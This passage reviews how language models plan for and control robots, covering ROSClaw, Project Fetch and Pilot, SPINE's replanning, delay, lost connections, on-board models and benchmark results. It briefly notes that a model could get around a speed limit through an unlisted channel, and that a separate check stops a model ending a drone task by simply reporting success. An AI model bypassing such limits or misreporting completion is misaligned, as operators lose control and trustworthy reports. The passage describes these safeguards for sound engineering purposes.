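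Without that help, the older models completed between 0 and 5.5% of the kitchen tasks. Part of the difficulty was measuring distance. Berman and colleagues added a cursor that the model could move across the gripper camera's image to identify the object under it and find out how far away it was. On ten tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. A low score under direct control may therefore reflect missing information about distance, which an engineer can sometimes supply without changing the model.

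Designers can give the model even more freedom by letting it set the turning force of each motor. The models mostly failed at this with legged robots, even though the researchers paused the simulation while each model prepared its reply. Slow replies are therefore not the only reason to leave balance to a low-level controller.

### Toloka's comparison on one robot

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes how Toloka, a company that supplies data for AI development, tried all three options on the same real robot, a two-armed machine from Trossen. The robot's low-level controller accepted positions or speeds for the grippers and returned their current positions, colour images and depth measurements. Between tests, Toloka changed only the software that turned this information into movement commands.

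Each of the two tests had 20 fixed scenes. In the easier test, the robot had to put the only object into the only container. The harder test had three objects and two containers, and the robot had to pick up a named object and put it in the correct container.

For the code-writing option, Astra wrote a program in advance. The program found the target using SAM 3, an existing model that outlines objects in images, then built a three-dimensional model of the scene and planned the arm's path. The robot succeeded in 60% of the easier scenes and 30% of the harder ones. The program was good at identifying the right object, but it failed almost every time on oddly shaped objects such as clamps, because nobody had anticipated them. One person produced the program with Astra's help in a couple of evenings, and Toropov estimates that this work used to take several engineers several months.

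With the command-library option, Astra read text descriptions and selected predefined movements. It succeeded in 25% of the easier scenes, while Jev, a classifier (a model that assigns each input to a category), succeeded in none of them.

When Astra controlled the robot directly, it succeeded in 90% of the harder scenes. Assuming one attempt per scene, that is 18 successes to the program's six, a difference far too large to be due to chance. However, each attempt cost about $5, and Toloka had to adjust the system for Astra's slow replies, whereas the finished program needed no further decisions from Astra.

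The most restricted option did worst, probably because it gave Astra less information and less precise control. A phrase such as "a clamp beside a box" leaves out the angle of the clamp's handles, which determines where a gripper should close. And if a predefined grasp would land a centimetre off, Astra could not shift it. Under direct control, Astra had the images and could correct the gripper's position between movements.

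Toloka's results fit this explanation but can't show whether text input or fixed movements limited Astra more, because it had both handicaps at once. Berman and colleagues tested the effect of text separately by replacing a model's camera images with detailed written descriptions. Newer models did slightly worse with the descriptions, and older ones did better. If Astra resembles those newer models, the fixed movements probably lowered its score more than the text did, and it might have scored much higher with a library of more adaptable movements.

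### HomeBody

HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech, gives Astra a library of that kind on a G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked in *HomeBody* whether such a robot still needs a vision-language-action model between the planner and its motor skills. They left that model out and had Astra call five skills: walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down, opening a drawer and picking something out of a drawer.

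Astra chooses a target for each skill, and the skill works out the movements. To pick something up, Astra selects the object in the robot's camera image, and to put it down, it selects a point in space where the hand should let go. The drawer skill lines the robot up with the handle, hooks it and walks the robot backwards. The skills use camera feedback to correct themselves and can retry after an error. They also return their results to Astra, which can change its next choice in response.

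The robot begins in a new kitchen with the instruction "You are a kitchen robot, please explore the space!" Astra chooses where to go, and the robot records video, depth images and laser scans along the way. Astra then builds a simulated copy of the room from the recordings. The copy and the stored images give Astra information about things the robot's camera no longer shows.

Huh and colleagues demonstrated two jobs in a kitchen that was new to the robot. In one, it gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled drink cartons. In the other, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to get it. The medicine was out of sight in a drawer, which Astra found in the stored images. The robot fetched the medicine, handed it over and then threw out a carton. Neither job required training data from that kitchen.

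Two filmed successes show that the design can work, but not how often it does. 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, notes that the medicine video is heavily sped up. It adds that the robot did not rummage through things the way people often do when they tidy, and none of the five skills covers rummaging.

### How ROSClaw connects a new robot

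A language model needs a description of a robot's functions before it can use them. In RACAS, a person writes that description. ROSClaw produces most of it automatically, using information from ROS 2. A robot that runs ROS 2 has many small programs that exchange messages through named channels, and other software can request a list of those channels. One channel might accept wheel speeds, while another carries readings from the laser scanner. ROSClaw regularly collects this list, along with each channel's message type, and adds it to the prompt with the robot's speed limits. The model then uses eight general tools, which include sending a message, reading a sensor, starting a longer action and taking a camera image.

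The automatic list can include functions that the model should not use, such as one that changes the robot's settings. ROSClaw therefore also needs an allowlist, which a person writes for each robot to specify the permitted functions. For the wheeled robot, Cardenas and colleagues permitted speed commands, navigation goals and sensor readings, and blocked changes to settings. Without an allowlist, a model could get around a speed limit by sending its command through a different channel.

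ROSClaw was tried on three robots: a wheeled TurtleBot3, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and the G1 humanoid. Moving it to another robot took 10 to 15 minutes and required no changes to ROSClaw's own code. That time covers the configuration and the allowlist for a robot that already has working ROS 2 software. A robot without it would need that software first, which would be most of the work.

The full set had 40 tasks, and the table gives completion rates in per cent for the 20 with a definite goal. The researchers ran each of these tasks ten times. They dropped tasks that a robot could not physically do, leaving 14 for the Go2 and ten for the G1.

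| Robot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot3 (wheeled) | 86.5 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 66.8 |
| Go2 (four-legged) | 83.0 | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.5 |
| G1 (humanoid) | 76.5 | 73.0 | 68.0 | 54.0 |

Every model did worse on the legged robots, though the size of the drop is uncertain because the task sets differ. The failures suggest that the cause is the legged robots' more complicated functions, such as choosing a gait or moving an arm. Many of these require ROS 2's procedure for longer actions rather than a simple message. In 41% of its failed runs on the G1, Llama sent a simple message where the robot needed this procedure. Claude used the procedure in 94% of the tasks that required it. The model automatically receives a list of function names, but it still has to use the functions correctly.

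### Project Fetch

ROSClaw works only if someone has already connected the robot's hardware to ROS 2. Anthropic's Project Fetch tested whether its language model Claude could help people connect to a robot's hardware, and later whether Claude could do so alone.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a first run in August 2025, in which eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, were randomly split into two teams. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude. They began with the manufacturer's handheld controller. Then they had to connect their own computers to the robot, read its camera and laser scanner, and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to write a program that would find and fetch the ball without a person steering.

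The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. There were several ways to connect, and wrong information online misled the team without Claude into rejecting the easiest one. That team had still not connected by lunch, so the organisers gave it a hint. It was faster, however, at writing a steering program and at working out how to track the robot's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects, including one that let a person tell the robot in plain language to walk forward or do push-ups.

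Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude came closer. Its robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around. The program looked for a green ball, and at first it failed when the ball lay on green artificial grass. With only two teams, the experiment is weak evidence about how much Claude helps. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed the other team more than it would slow people who had never relied on it.

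Claude Opus 4.1, the model from that first run, could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports a second phase from June 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. Opus 4.7 wrote the software that read the camera and the laser scanner, steered the robot, tracked its position and detected the ball.

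Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. Much of the model's code worked the first time, and it wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. The times were fairly consistent across three trials, although one took much longer to detect the ball, probably because the model had chosen an outdated detection method. The comparison suggests that connecting a commercially available robot, which took beginners hours in 2025, can now take minutes. Because both human teams were beginners, it doesn't show how Opus 4.7 would compare with an experienced roboticist.

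Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could position the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but it controlled the ball too poorly to bring it back. People with the handheld controller had managed this after some practice, because they could see the ball drift off course and adjust the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball without a person steering. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could probably do the same with more time and supporting software.

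### Project Pilot

Anthropic and the company Andon Labs gave models a harder software-writing job, getting a drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes how Andon Labs divided the job into five parts: mapping the office from video, locating the drone on the map, flying it between rooms, recognising the person from a photograph and following them. Andon Labs first wrote its own software for each part with the help of coding agents, and used the results as the standard to beat.

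Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models tested. In simulation, its best runs met the standard on every part except mapping, where the best result was a little under half of Andon Labs' own. On the real drone, its software followed a person more closely than Andon Labs' version did. But errors in its map also disrupted the software that located and steered the drone, and the drone flew at a wall the system had identified as a doorway.

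Fable 5's average run met the standard on only three of the five parts. The conditions were also fairly easy, with slow flight, one floor plan and few people. Anthropic estimates that models' best runs are about six months ahead of their typical ones. Someone who has a model write control software in the field will usually get a typical run, so the software needs a test flight before anyone relies on it.

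## Replanning, delay and lost connections

In Project Pilot, a drone flew at a wall because its software had marked a doorway there. Any robot that relies on a map can make this mistake, and it is more likely when the map predates storm damage or building work. A prompted robot can recover if its software reports the discrepancy in the prompt and the language model writes a new plan. But the model takes seconds to reply, and it usually runs in a distant data centre that the robot can reach only by radio.

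SPINE, a planning system from the University of Pennsylvania, is a well-documented attempt to make this work outdoors. Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues (2024) designed it for missions in which the operator states a concern and the robot works out the steps.

### How SPINE revises a plan

One of SPINE's test missions was "Communications are down, why?" The mission didn't specify a radio tower, a route or anything to inspect, so the language model (GPT-4 in the first version) had to infer that radio towers mattered. The robot's map showed two towers but no complete path to either, so it also had to find a way there.

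SPINE's semantic map consists of regions, where the robot can stand, and objects, such as a tower or a boat. A connection between two regions means that the robot can travel from one to the other. A connection between an object and a region means that the robot can see the object from there. Software writes all of this out as text for the prompt. In a simple example from the paper, the operator needs to cross a river, and the map contains only the robot's starting point and a dock:

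```
{"regions": [{"name": "region_1", "coords": [0, 0]},
             {"name": "dock", "coords": [0, 1]}],
 "objects": [],
 "region_connections": [["region_1", "dock"]],
 "object_connections": [],
 "robot_location": "region_1"}
```

There is a boat beyond the dock, but it isn't on the map yet. In a sensible reply, the model sets the goal of finding something to cross the river with and has the object detector look for boats. The model then sends the robot to map the area around the dock, because people often keep boats there. When the detector finds the boat, the software adds the boat and its position to the prompt. The model can then report the boat to the operator and end the mission.

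As in SayComply, the robot carries out only the first step of a proposed plan before the model gets an update and can change the rest. Before the robot moves, a plan checker checks that each command exists and has the right type of input, and that the current map contains a path to each destination. If the plan sends the robot somewhere off the map, the software searches for a clear path in that direction. When an obstacle blocks the way, the robot goes to the nearest point it can reach, and the model gets a message explaining why it stopped there.

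Suppose the river map also showed a landing place on the far bank, with no connection to the dock, and the model's plan sent the robot there. The checker would reject the plan with an error message that lists the landing place as unreachable and suggests exploring from the closest point the robot can reach. The software adds this message to the prompt, and the model tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, the software notifies the operator and invites a new instruction.

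Ravichandran and colleagues tested the checker's contribution by deleting random parts of the map and running the same mission with and without the checker. The checker helped more when more of the map was missing, because the model tended to invent connections and places to explore. The researchers averaged only four runs for each condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The checker establishes only that a route exists, so enforcing a rule such as "stay out of the east corridor" requires stricter methods that use formal logic or simulation.

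A plan can pass the check and still fail because the map is wrong. For example, an old satellite image may show an open path where somebody has since put up a fence. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) describes how SPINE handles this. The low-level controller searches for a way around the obstacle. If it finds none within a set time, SPINE deletes the connection from the map and reports the deletion to the model, which can choose another route. In two long demonstrations, SPINE deleted 8 and 15 connections. Deletion could make the map wrong if the obstacle was temporary, such as a lorry that later drove away.

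Replanning was much faster than mapping everything first. In the original real-world tests, SPINE averaged 1,126 seconds and 224 metres per mission. The same kind of planner took 3,701 seconds and 571 metres when it needed a full map before starting. An operator who spelled out every step completed the mission slightly faster than SPINE, in 1,035 seconds, but had to send five messages instead of one.

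In simulation, SPINE completed 94.3% of its missions, while both alternatives completed all of theirs. The failures came from the mission about communications. In some runs the robot found the first tower damaged, and the model ended the mission without inspecting the second. SPINE's checker can't catch this mistake, because ending a mission is always a valid command. SayCan's language model had made the same sort of mistake two years earlier.

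Replanning is also a poor substitute for a map. Cladera and colleagues sent a wheeled robot to assess a simulated chemical spill about 100 metres away. With no starting map, it failed in all three attempts. It succeeded in five of six attempts when a drone flew ahead and sent it a map, and in all three when it had a full map from satellite images. The language model was bad at exploring systematically over long distances.

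### The outdoor trials

In their 2025 field report, Ravichandran and colleagues list 14 runs of eight missions with a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. By then SPINE used GPT-4o. The sites included an office park and open countryside, and the distances ranged from about 100 metres to more than a kilometre. SPINE completed 12 of the 14 runs.

In one mission, the operator had heard that a bridge was blocked and asked the robot to check. The robot drove there, mapped the bridge, and used an image-description model to examine what it found. SPINE replied that a construction cone and a person were probably blocking the way. SPINE completed this mission in all four runs.

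In another mission, the operator asked the robot to inspect a black vehicle at the end of a driveway, but the vehicle was at the beginning. The robot found nothing at the end. A robot with a fixed route would have returned without finding the vehicle, but this one went back to the vehicles it had passed and used the image-description model to check whether each one was black.

Both failures happened on the longest mission, a trip of about 1.2 kilometres to check for activity near some red houses. SPINE completed it once in three tries. In one failed run, a gust blew leaves around the robot's lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The robot used the scanner's readings to estimate its movement, and the leaves made the estimate so inaccurate that it never recovered. In the other, the robot lost its connection and could no longer reach GPT-4o. Both problems are more likely on a long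 trip, and better planning would not have prevented either failure.

Two of the 12 completed missions also required the operator to take over. The lidar could not detect anything closer than about a metre, so an obstacle that came within that distance disappeared from the robot's map, and the robot tried to drive through it. The operator steered the robot clear by hand, and SPINE then continued the mission.

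Takeovers were more common in two longer demonstrations with a drone and a wheeled robot. The wheeled robot covered about 700 metres each time, in 35 and 40 minutes, and drove itself 90% and 93% of the time. People took over because of buses, trucks, and potholes, puddles and kerbs that the robot's obstacle detection missed. The operators were busy even when they were not driving, since they sent 21 messages in one demonstration and 19 in the other.

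### Sensing errors that reach the prompt

A language model that plans from text can't recognise a wrong label unless something else in the prompt contradicts it. The field report describes a search for roadworks in which the object detector labelled ordinary cars as construction vehicles, a building as a safety barrier and a puddle as a construction worker.

The mission probably contributed to these mistakes. SPINE's language model chooses the labels that the detector looks for, and for a mission about roadworks it chooses labels such as "construction vehicle" and "pothole". If "car" isn't on the list, "construction vehicle" may be the closest match for a parked car. The prompt then lists construction vehicles in the car park, and the model may report roadworks that do not exist. The plan checker doesn't catch this error, because the robot can drive to the object.

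Giving the detector labels for things nobody is looking for can prevent some false detections. When Cladera and colleagues had their drone map roads, it often marked buildings and cars as road. They added "building" and "car" to the detector's list and discarded any detections with those labels, which reduced the errors. But when they checked the drone's object detections by hand on two sets of flight data, 127 of 708 were false in one and 59 of 388 in the other, or roughly one in six.

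A model can also describe a scene correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. The Pennsylvania researchers had robots look for injured people using image-description models of different sizes. A model with 70 billion parameters mentioned blood on a person's clothes and concluded that the person was injured, while one with 7 billion also mentioned blood but concluded that the person was not injured. The researchers offer this as an observation and give no error rates. Still, it suggests putting the whole description into the prompt rather than just the conclusion, so that the planner or the operator might notice the contradiction.

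Even a correct observation goes out of date when the scene keeps changing. Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation*, studied a simulated city rescue in which fire spread and people moved. They identified several problems with using a language model to direct such a mission. Its prompt grows without limit, its reasoning gets worse as the number of robots and targets increases, and it stops monitoring the area once the robots have covered it.

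Their system labels old observations as old in the prompt, and it prompts the model again whenever a task ends or something important happens. It rescued 98% of the simulated civilians, compared with 89% for the best alternative, and used about a sixth as many tokens. Conventional software also handled part of the coordination, so the changes to the prompt may account for only some of the improvement.

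The growing prompt matters less on short missions. *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025) extended SPINE to teams of up to four robots, which completed 87.5% of their real-world missions. The prompt contained every map update and result, including messages that the path between two named places was blocked. The longest prompt reached about 60,000 tokens, well below the million or more that current models accept. A search that runs for days could not keep everything in the prompt.

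### What a delay costs

The distance a robot covers while it waits for a reply is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, a six-second wait gives:

1.5 m/s × 6 s = 9 m

A low-level controller that runs ten times a second gets new information every tenth of a second:

1.5 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.15 m

If someone steps out four metres ahead, the robot will reach them before the language model has replied, while the controller will have had more than 20 chances to brake. (These figures leave out the distance the robot needs to stop.) SPINE therefore leaves obstacle avoidance to the controller and has a target speed of only 0.5 metres per second.

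A robot can stand still until the reply arrives, but the people and vehicles around it keep moving. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers nine metres during a six-second wait, so a plan can be out of date before the robot begins it.

*Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (Ravichandran, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) measured how long GPT-4o took to reply to SPINE's queries. The average was 3.64 seconds over a wired connection. Adding 200 milliseconds of network delay to imitate a satellite link and field radios raised it to 4.90 seconds. The increase was much larger than 200 milliseconds, probably because each query involves several exchanges between the robot and the server.

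Delays of this length add little to SPINE's mission time because it seldom queries the model. Its real-world missions averaged 8.3 queries and lasted 1,126 seconds on average. At 4.90 seconds each, the replies would take about 41 seconds, less than 4% of that time.

A robot that needs a reply from a language model before every movement spends most of its time waiting. In *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, Gorpynich (2026) reported on such a test in December 2026. Claude had to fly a small Ryze Tello drone around a room, find a picture on the wall and centre it in the camera's view. Each step took about nine seconds, including 0.5 seconds to get a camera image, 0.1 seconds to estimate distances from it, 5.6 seconds to wait for Claude and two to three seconds to move.

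The table shows how far a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel during each of these delays. The drone itself moved in short, separate steps.

| What the robot is waiting for | Time (s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Next cycle of a controller running ten times a second | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| SPINE's object detector | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SPINE's image-description model | 1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o, wired connection | 3.64 | 5.5 |
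| GPT-4o, simulated field connection | 4.90 | 7.4 |
| Gorpynich's drone, from image to decision | 6.2 | 9.3 |

Claude could move the drone only by sending requests to a guard in Gorpynich's software, which either passed them on or blocked them. The Tello has no obstacle sensors, so a separate model estimated the distance to everything in the camera image. The guard blocked any move that would end within 0.35 metres of something the camera had seen, a margin that Gorpynich chose through testing. Another program compared the camera image with the target picture, so that Claude could not end the task just by reporting success.

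The guard does not protect against a lamp behind the drone that the camera has never seen. It may also miss a person who walks into the drone's path while Claude is preparing its reply, because the distance estimates come from an earlier image. Gorpynich published two videos of the flights but no success rate, so the test is better evidence about delay than about reliability.

Smaller models trained to control a robot are much faster. In *LiteVLA-Edge*, Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a compact vision-language-action model on a computer small enough for a robot to carry. The model took 150.5 milliseconds to turn an image into an action, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel about 23 centimetres in that time. They present this as proof that the timing is feasible and leave tests of task performance for later. The model needed fine-tuning on examples of images and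 actions.

### When the connection drops

SPINE's mapping, object detection and motor control ran on the robot, and only the language model ran elsewhere. A Jackal that loses its connection can still avoid obstacles and finish its current command, but after that it cannot decide what to do next.

To keep the connection, the Pennsylvania team used mesh radios, which pass data from one to another until it reaches a base station. The base station connected to the internet through a 5G network or, at remote sites, by satellite. The team extended the range by carrying extra radios to suitable spots around the site to serve as relays. They also had to set up separate frequencies for different robots. A rescue team may not have time to do all this, and the robot on the 1.2-kilometre mission still lost contact.

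They advise that a robot should be able to work alone for a while and find its way back into radio range. Conventional software has to handle this, because a robot that has lost its connection can't ask a remote model what to do. The right response depends on the job. Stopping may be fine for a wheeled robot in an empty car park but not for one in the path of a fire. A drone that stops moving still uses power to hover, and the Pennsylvania drone and wheeled robot each had about 30 minutes of battery life.

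If a drone receives an order to fly forward 50 centimetres but its confirmation is lost, the software can't determine whether the drone has moved. Repeating the order might move it a full metre in total, perhaps into a wall. Gorpynich's software therefore never repeats a movement command. It is safer to take a new picture and use it to decide the next move.

Information that isn't urgent can be sent later, when there is a connection. In the air-ground trials, the drone stored its map, flew to where it expected to find the wheeled robot and passed the map on when it came within range. The maps were small enough for this to work well, at about 40 kilobytes after ten minutes. The wheeled robot could not delay its queries to GPT-4o, because it needed each answer before continuing.

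### Carrying a smaller model on board

A model that runs on the robot avoids the connection problem, but it has to be small. According to the field report, a modern on-board computer has 5 to 20 gigabytes of graphics memory, far too little for a leading language model. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore tried distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on plans that GPT-4o had written.

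Each model then had to plan 11 missions using maps from earlier trials. GPT-4o produced a correct plan for 100% of them, the distilled model for 72.7%, and the same small model without the extra training for 9.2%. This last model had the same instructions and examples in its prompt as GPT-4o, so prompting alone was not enough for a model of that size.

One mission was to identify places a drone could not see from above. GPT-4o correctly sent the robot inside a building and to an area under trees. The distilled model chose both places but added an open field. The untrained model sent the robot to a car park.

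The 72.7% probably overstates how useful the distilled model would have been in the field. The test covered only short plans, and the model often failed to respond properly to map changes, which is a planner's main job in an unfamiliar place. The model did fly a real drone with no outside connection and got three of four simple missions right on the first try. In the other, it confused the northern car park with the southern one.

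Later in 2025, several of the same researchers improved the training with PRISM, a method that doesn't require anyone to collect data or build a simulator. GPT-4o invents a place and a task, and the software hides part of the map. GPT-4o then plans with the incomplete map and receives more of it as the imaginary robot explores. The software discards runs that never finish, and the small model learns from the rest.

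Llama 3.2 trained in this way succeeded on 92% of SPINE's mapping and exploration tasks, compared with 98% for GPT-4o and 13.5% for Llama without the training. In a smaller test with 11 tasks, success fell from 90.9% to 63.6% when the researchers trained the model on complete maps. Without practice at coping with missing information, the model failed on tasks that required repeated replanning. Success was lower still, at 45.5%, when they kept unfinished runs in the training data. Even with the full method, the model was weaker than GPT-4o at exploring from vague instructions, succeeding 75% of the time compared with 83%.

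On the wheeled robot, the small model's average reply time was within 200 milliseconds of GPT-4o's when GPT-4o used a wired connection. When GPT-4o used the simulated field connection, the small model was more than a second faster, and its timing varied less. However, the small model loses some of the convenience of prompting. A robot with new commands would probably need another round of fine-tuning on new training data, though software can generate that data.

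By 2026, an off-the-shelf model could do part of the job without extra training. *Offline Vision-Language Navigation with Geometric Goal Localization for Outdoor Environments* (Salmasi, Yu and Westerlund, 2026) compared 17 small models with four remote ones on 350 navigation instructions. Each model had to extract the destination, the required movements, and the things to avoid or give way to. The score ran from 0 to 1 and fell when a model left something out or added something wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 0.775 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.765, a difference that could be due to chance. Size still mattered, since a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 0.325.

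Qwen2.5-7B took 1.13 seconds on a laptop and 5.27 seconds on a Jetson Orin NX, a small Nvidia computer for robots. GPT-5.5 took 9.95 seconds over the internet. Salmasi and colleagues then ran their whole system on a wheeled robot outdoors, without any network connection. The robot reached its goal in 31 of 32 trials, which included driving around pedestrians and telling a green dumpster from a similar object 26 metres away. Runs with some imperfect driving still counted as successes. In one of them, the robot obeyed the rule about keeping clear of a traffic cone for only about half of its route.

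The language model only partly explains that result. An older system run for comparison succeeded in only 25% and 38% of trials in two of the four scenarios, mainly because it relied on a remote model's estimate of the distance to the goal. The new system measured the distance with lidar and reduced the average error from 2.05 metres to 0.20. Its language model ran only once, at the start of each mission, so the delay was almost harmless. But unlike SPINE, the new system can't come up with another approach when the original instruction no longer fits.

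*HEROIC* (2026) describes a team of aerial and ground robots whose on-board language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, handle longer missions. The design keeps the models out of the fast control loop, so their slow replies don't delay the robots' movements. So far, the team exists only in a simulation that imitates the delays of on-board computers.

Small models can also learn from a plan checker during training. In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on tasks such as tightening two nuts in a required order. The model proposed several plans for each task, and a checker scored them. Plans that broke a safety rule scored worse than safe plans that fell short of the goal, and only safe plans that reached the goal earned the full reward.

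The trained models drew an average of 18 to 26 watts on a Jetson Orin, which is low enough even for the Pennsylvania drone, whose designers allowed 100 watts for its computing. But they produced successful plans for only 70.5% to 76.0% of the test tasks, so Xu and colleagues keep the checker running on the robot and have the model revise any plan the checker rejects. SPINE contacts the operator when repeated revisions fail. A robot out of radio range can't do that, so its conventional software needs a safe default, such as going back the way it came.

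## How often prompted robots succeed

Success rates from different experiments are hard to compare, because each describes one robot, one set of tasks and one rule for counting a success. GPT-4's 97% on CLEAR and SPINE's 12 completed runs out of 14 both come from teams that tested their own systems on tasks they chose. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at Toyota Research Institute, describes meaningful evaluation on real robots as a challenge that has slowed the field. In autumn 2026, several companies published tests of general-purpose language models controlling the same robot, with counts of how often each model finished the job.

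### A simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes AA-Robotics-Sim, in which a model controls a simulated Unitree G1, the humanoid that HomeBody used. The simulated robot has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model moves it by writing and running code.

For each of ten tasks, the model first gets five practice episodes in five different scenes. Afterwards it keeps only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. It then gets ten scored episodes, each with a new room, lighting and layout, and starts each one from a fresh copy of those files. The practice doesn't change the model itself, but the files it wrote in effect become part of its prompt.

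GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra's lead is probably real, while the difference between the other two could easily be chance. Artificial Analysis also gives partial credit, which brings Astra's score to 71.0 out of 100. The success count is more useful to an operator, because someone still has to finish a task that the robot leaves partly done.

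GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes were spread unevenly across tasks. It succeeded in every episode of playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Like every other model, it also walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. Those four tasks account for 40 of its successes. It failed every laundry episode and succeeded in 21 of the 50 episodes of the other five tasks: making a chess move, putting a box on a shelf, loading a dishwasher, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants.

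The robots did worst at loading dishwashers and washing machines. In 90 dishwasher episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack. No model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

The scoring rules affect how much a mistake matters. On the piano, only the last keys pressed have to match the melody, so a model that hits a wrong note can start again. In the coffee task, the robot can spill no more than 5% of the water, and it cannot put spilled water back.

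### Physical arms

RoboCurve connected GPT-6 Astra, the September model, to two real robot arms. Astra controlled the grippers directly, using images from three cameras, according to *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese press report by 机器之心.

Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 of 20 for Claude Fable 5.1. But Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20 attempts. It often found the piece, gripped the knob and carried it to the recess, then failed at the last few millimetres. The arms and cameras were the same for both tasks, so a high score on one tabletop task is a poor predictor of the score on another.

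XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, runs a larger test called Ember-0. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), two-armed robots at six workstations attempt 16 tasks 30 times each, and XDOF can run all 480 trials in a day. People then label the steps, failed grasps and collisions in each trial. In one task, the robot must pull a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. In others, it must tilt a tray to roll a ball into a bowl, look for a hidden marker pen, or move a crisp without crushing it.

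GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% on these tasks. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%. The biggest improvement was in picking up bread with tongs, which went from 10% to 90% and accounts for 5 of the 21.6 points gained. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, two tasks no model had done before on Ember-0. XDOF had recorded 143 valid attempts at unfolding the T-shirt without a success.

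Cloth and rope are difficult because they change shape whenever the robot touches them. The robots in Ember-0 have no sense of touch and cannot adjust their grip while they wait for the model's next reply. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore has to predict what a fold of cloth will do over a whole movement. It still fails more than half the time across the 16 tasks.

In AA-Robotics, which Artificial Analysis ran on physical arms in October, one model finished a tower and then spoiled it by continuing to work. The language models in SayCan and SPINE sometimes ended a job too early. A separate program that checks whether the goal has been met, like the one on Gorpynich's drone, could help prevent both mistakes.

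The model can also do all of its work before the trial begins. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports on ACE-CaP-0, a project in which Claude Opus 5.5 helped develop programs for a two-armed robot. The programs then ran without the model and succeeded in 92.1% of trials across eight tasks. Toloka's program, which Astra wrote, did much worse, but the tasks differ, so the results don't show which model writes better robot programs. The ACE-CaP-0 result does show that a program developed for a known set of tasks can be dependable.

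### Why simulation scores run high

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, by the Chinese AI company SenseTime, reports near-perfect scores for GPT-6 Astra in simulation but failures on real robots. Simulated tests may still be useful for comparing models. NVIDIA reports that the ranking of robot-control models on its simulated benchmark correlates strongly with their ranking on RoboArena, which uses real robots.

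Both findings can be true, because a simulated test can rank models correctly while overstating how often they succeed. If every model succeeded half as often on a real robot as in simulation, their order would stay the same, but every simulated score would be twice the real one. An operator can therefore use a simulated test to choose between models, but should not expect the winner's score to hold on a real robot. AA-Robotics-Sim is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra controls a humanoid better than Fable 5.2 does, but weaker evidence that a real G1 would succeed 61% of the time.

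### What a small number of trials can show

In September 2026, a video of a cheap robot arm painting the Golden Gate Bridge under Astra's control spread widely. Williams notes that the good result came after five iterations. A video like this shows that a result is possible, but not how often it would happen again.

Counting trials is better, but the usual number of trials leaves a lot of uncertainty. The table gives the range of true success rates that fit each result (95% interval).

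| Test | Successes | Observed rate | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCurve, block in bowl | 19 of 20 | 95% | 75% to almost 100% |
| RoboCurve, puzzle piece | 2 of 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| Ember-0, bread with tongs | 27 of 30 | 90% | 73% to 98% |
| ACE-CaP-0, all eight tasks | 221 of 240 | 92% | 88% to 95% |

This uncertainty is far too small to explain the contrast between the block and the puzzle piece, but it could explain the difference between 95% for the block and 90% for the bread, which also come from different tasks.

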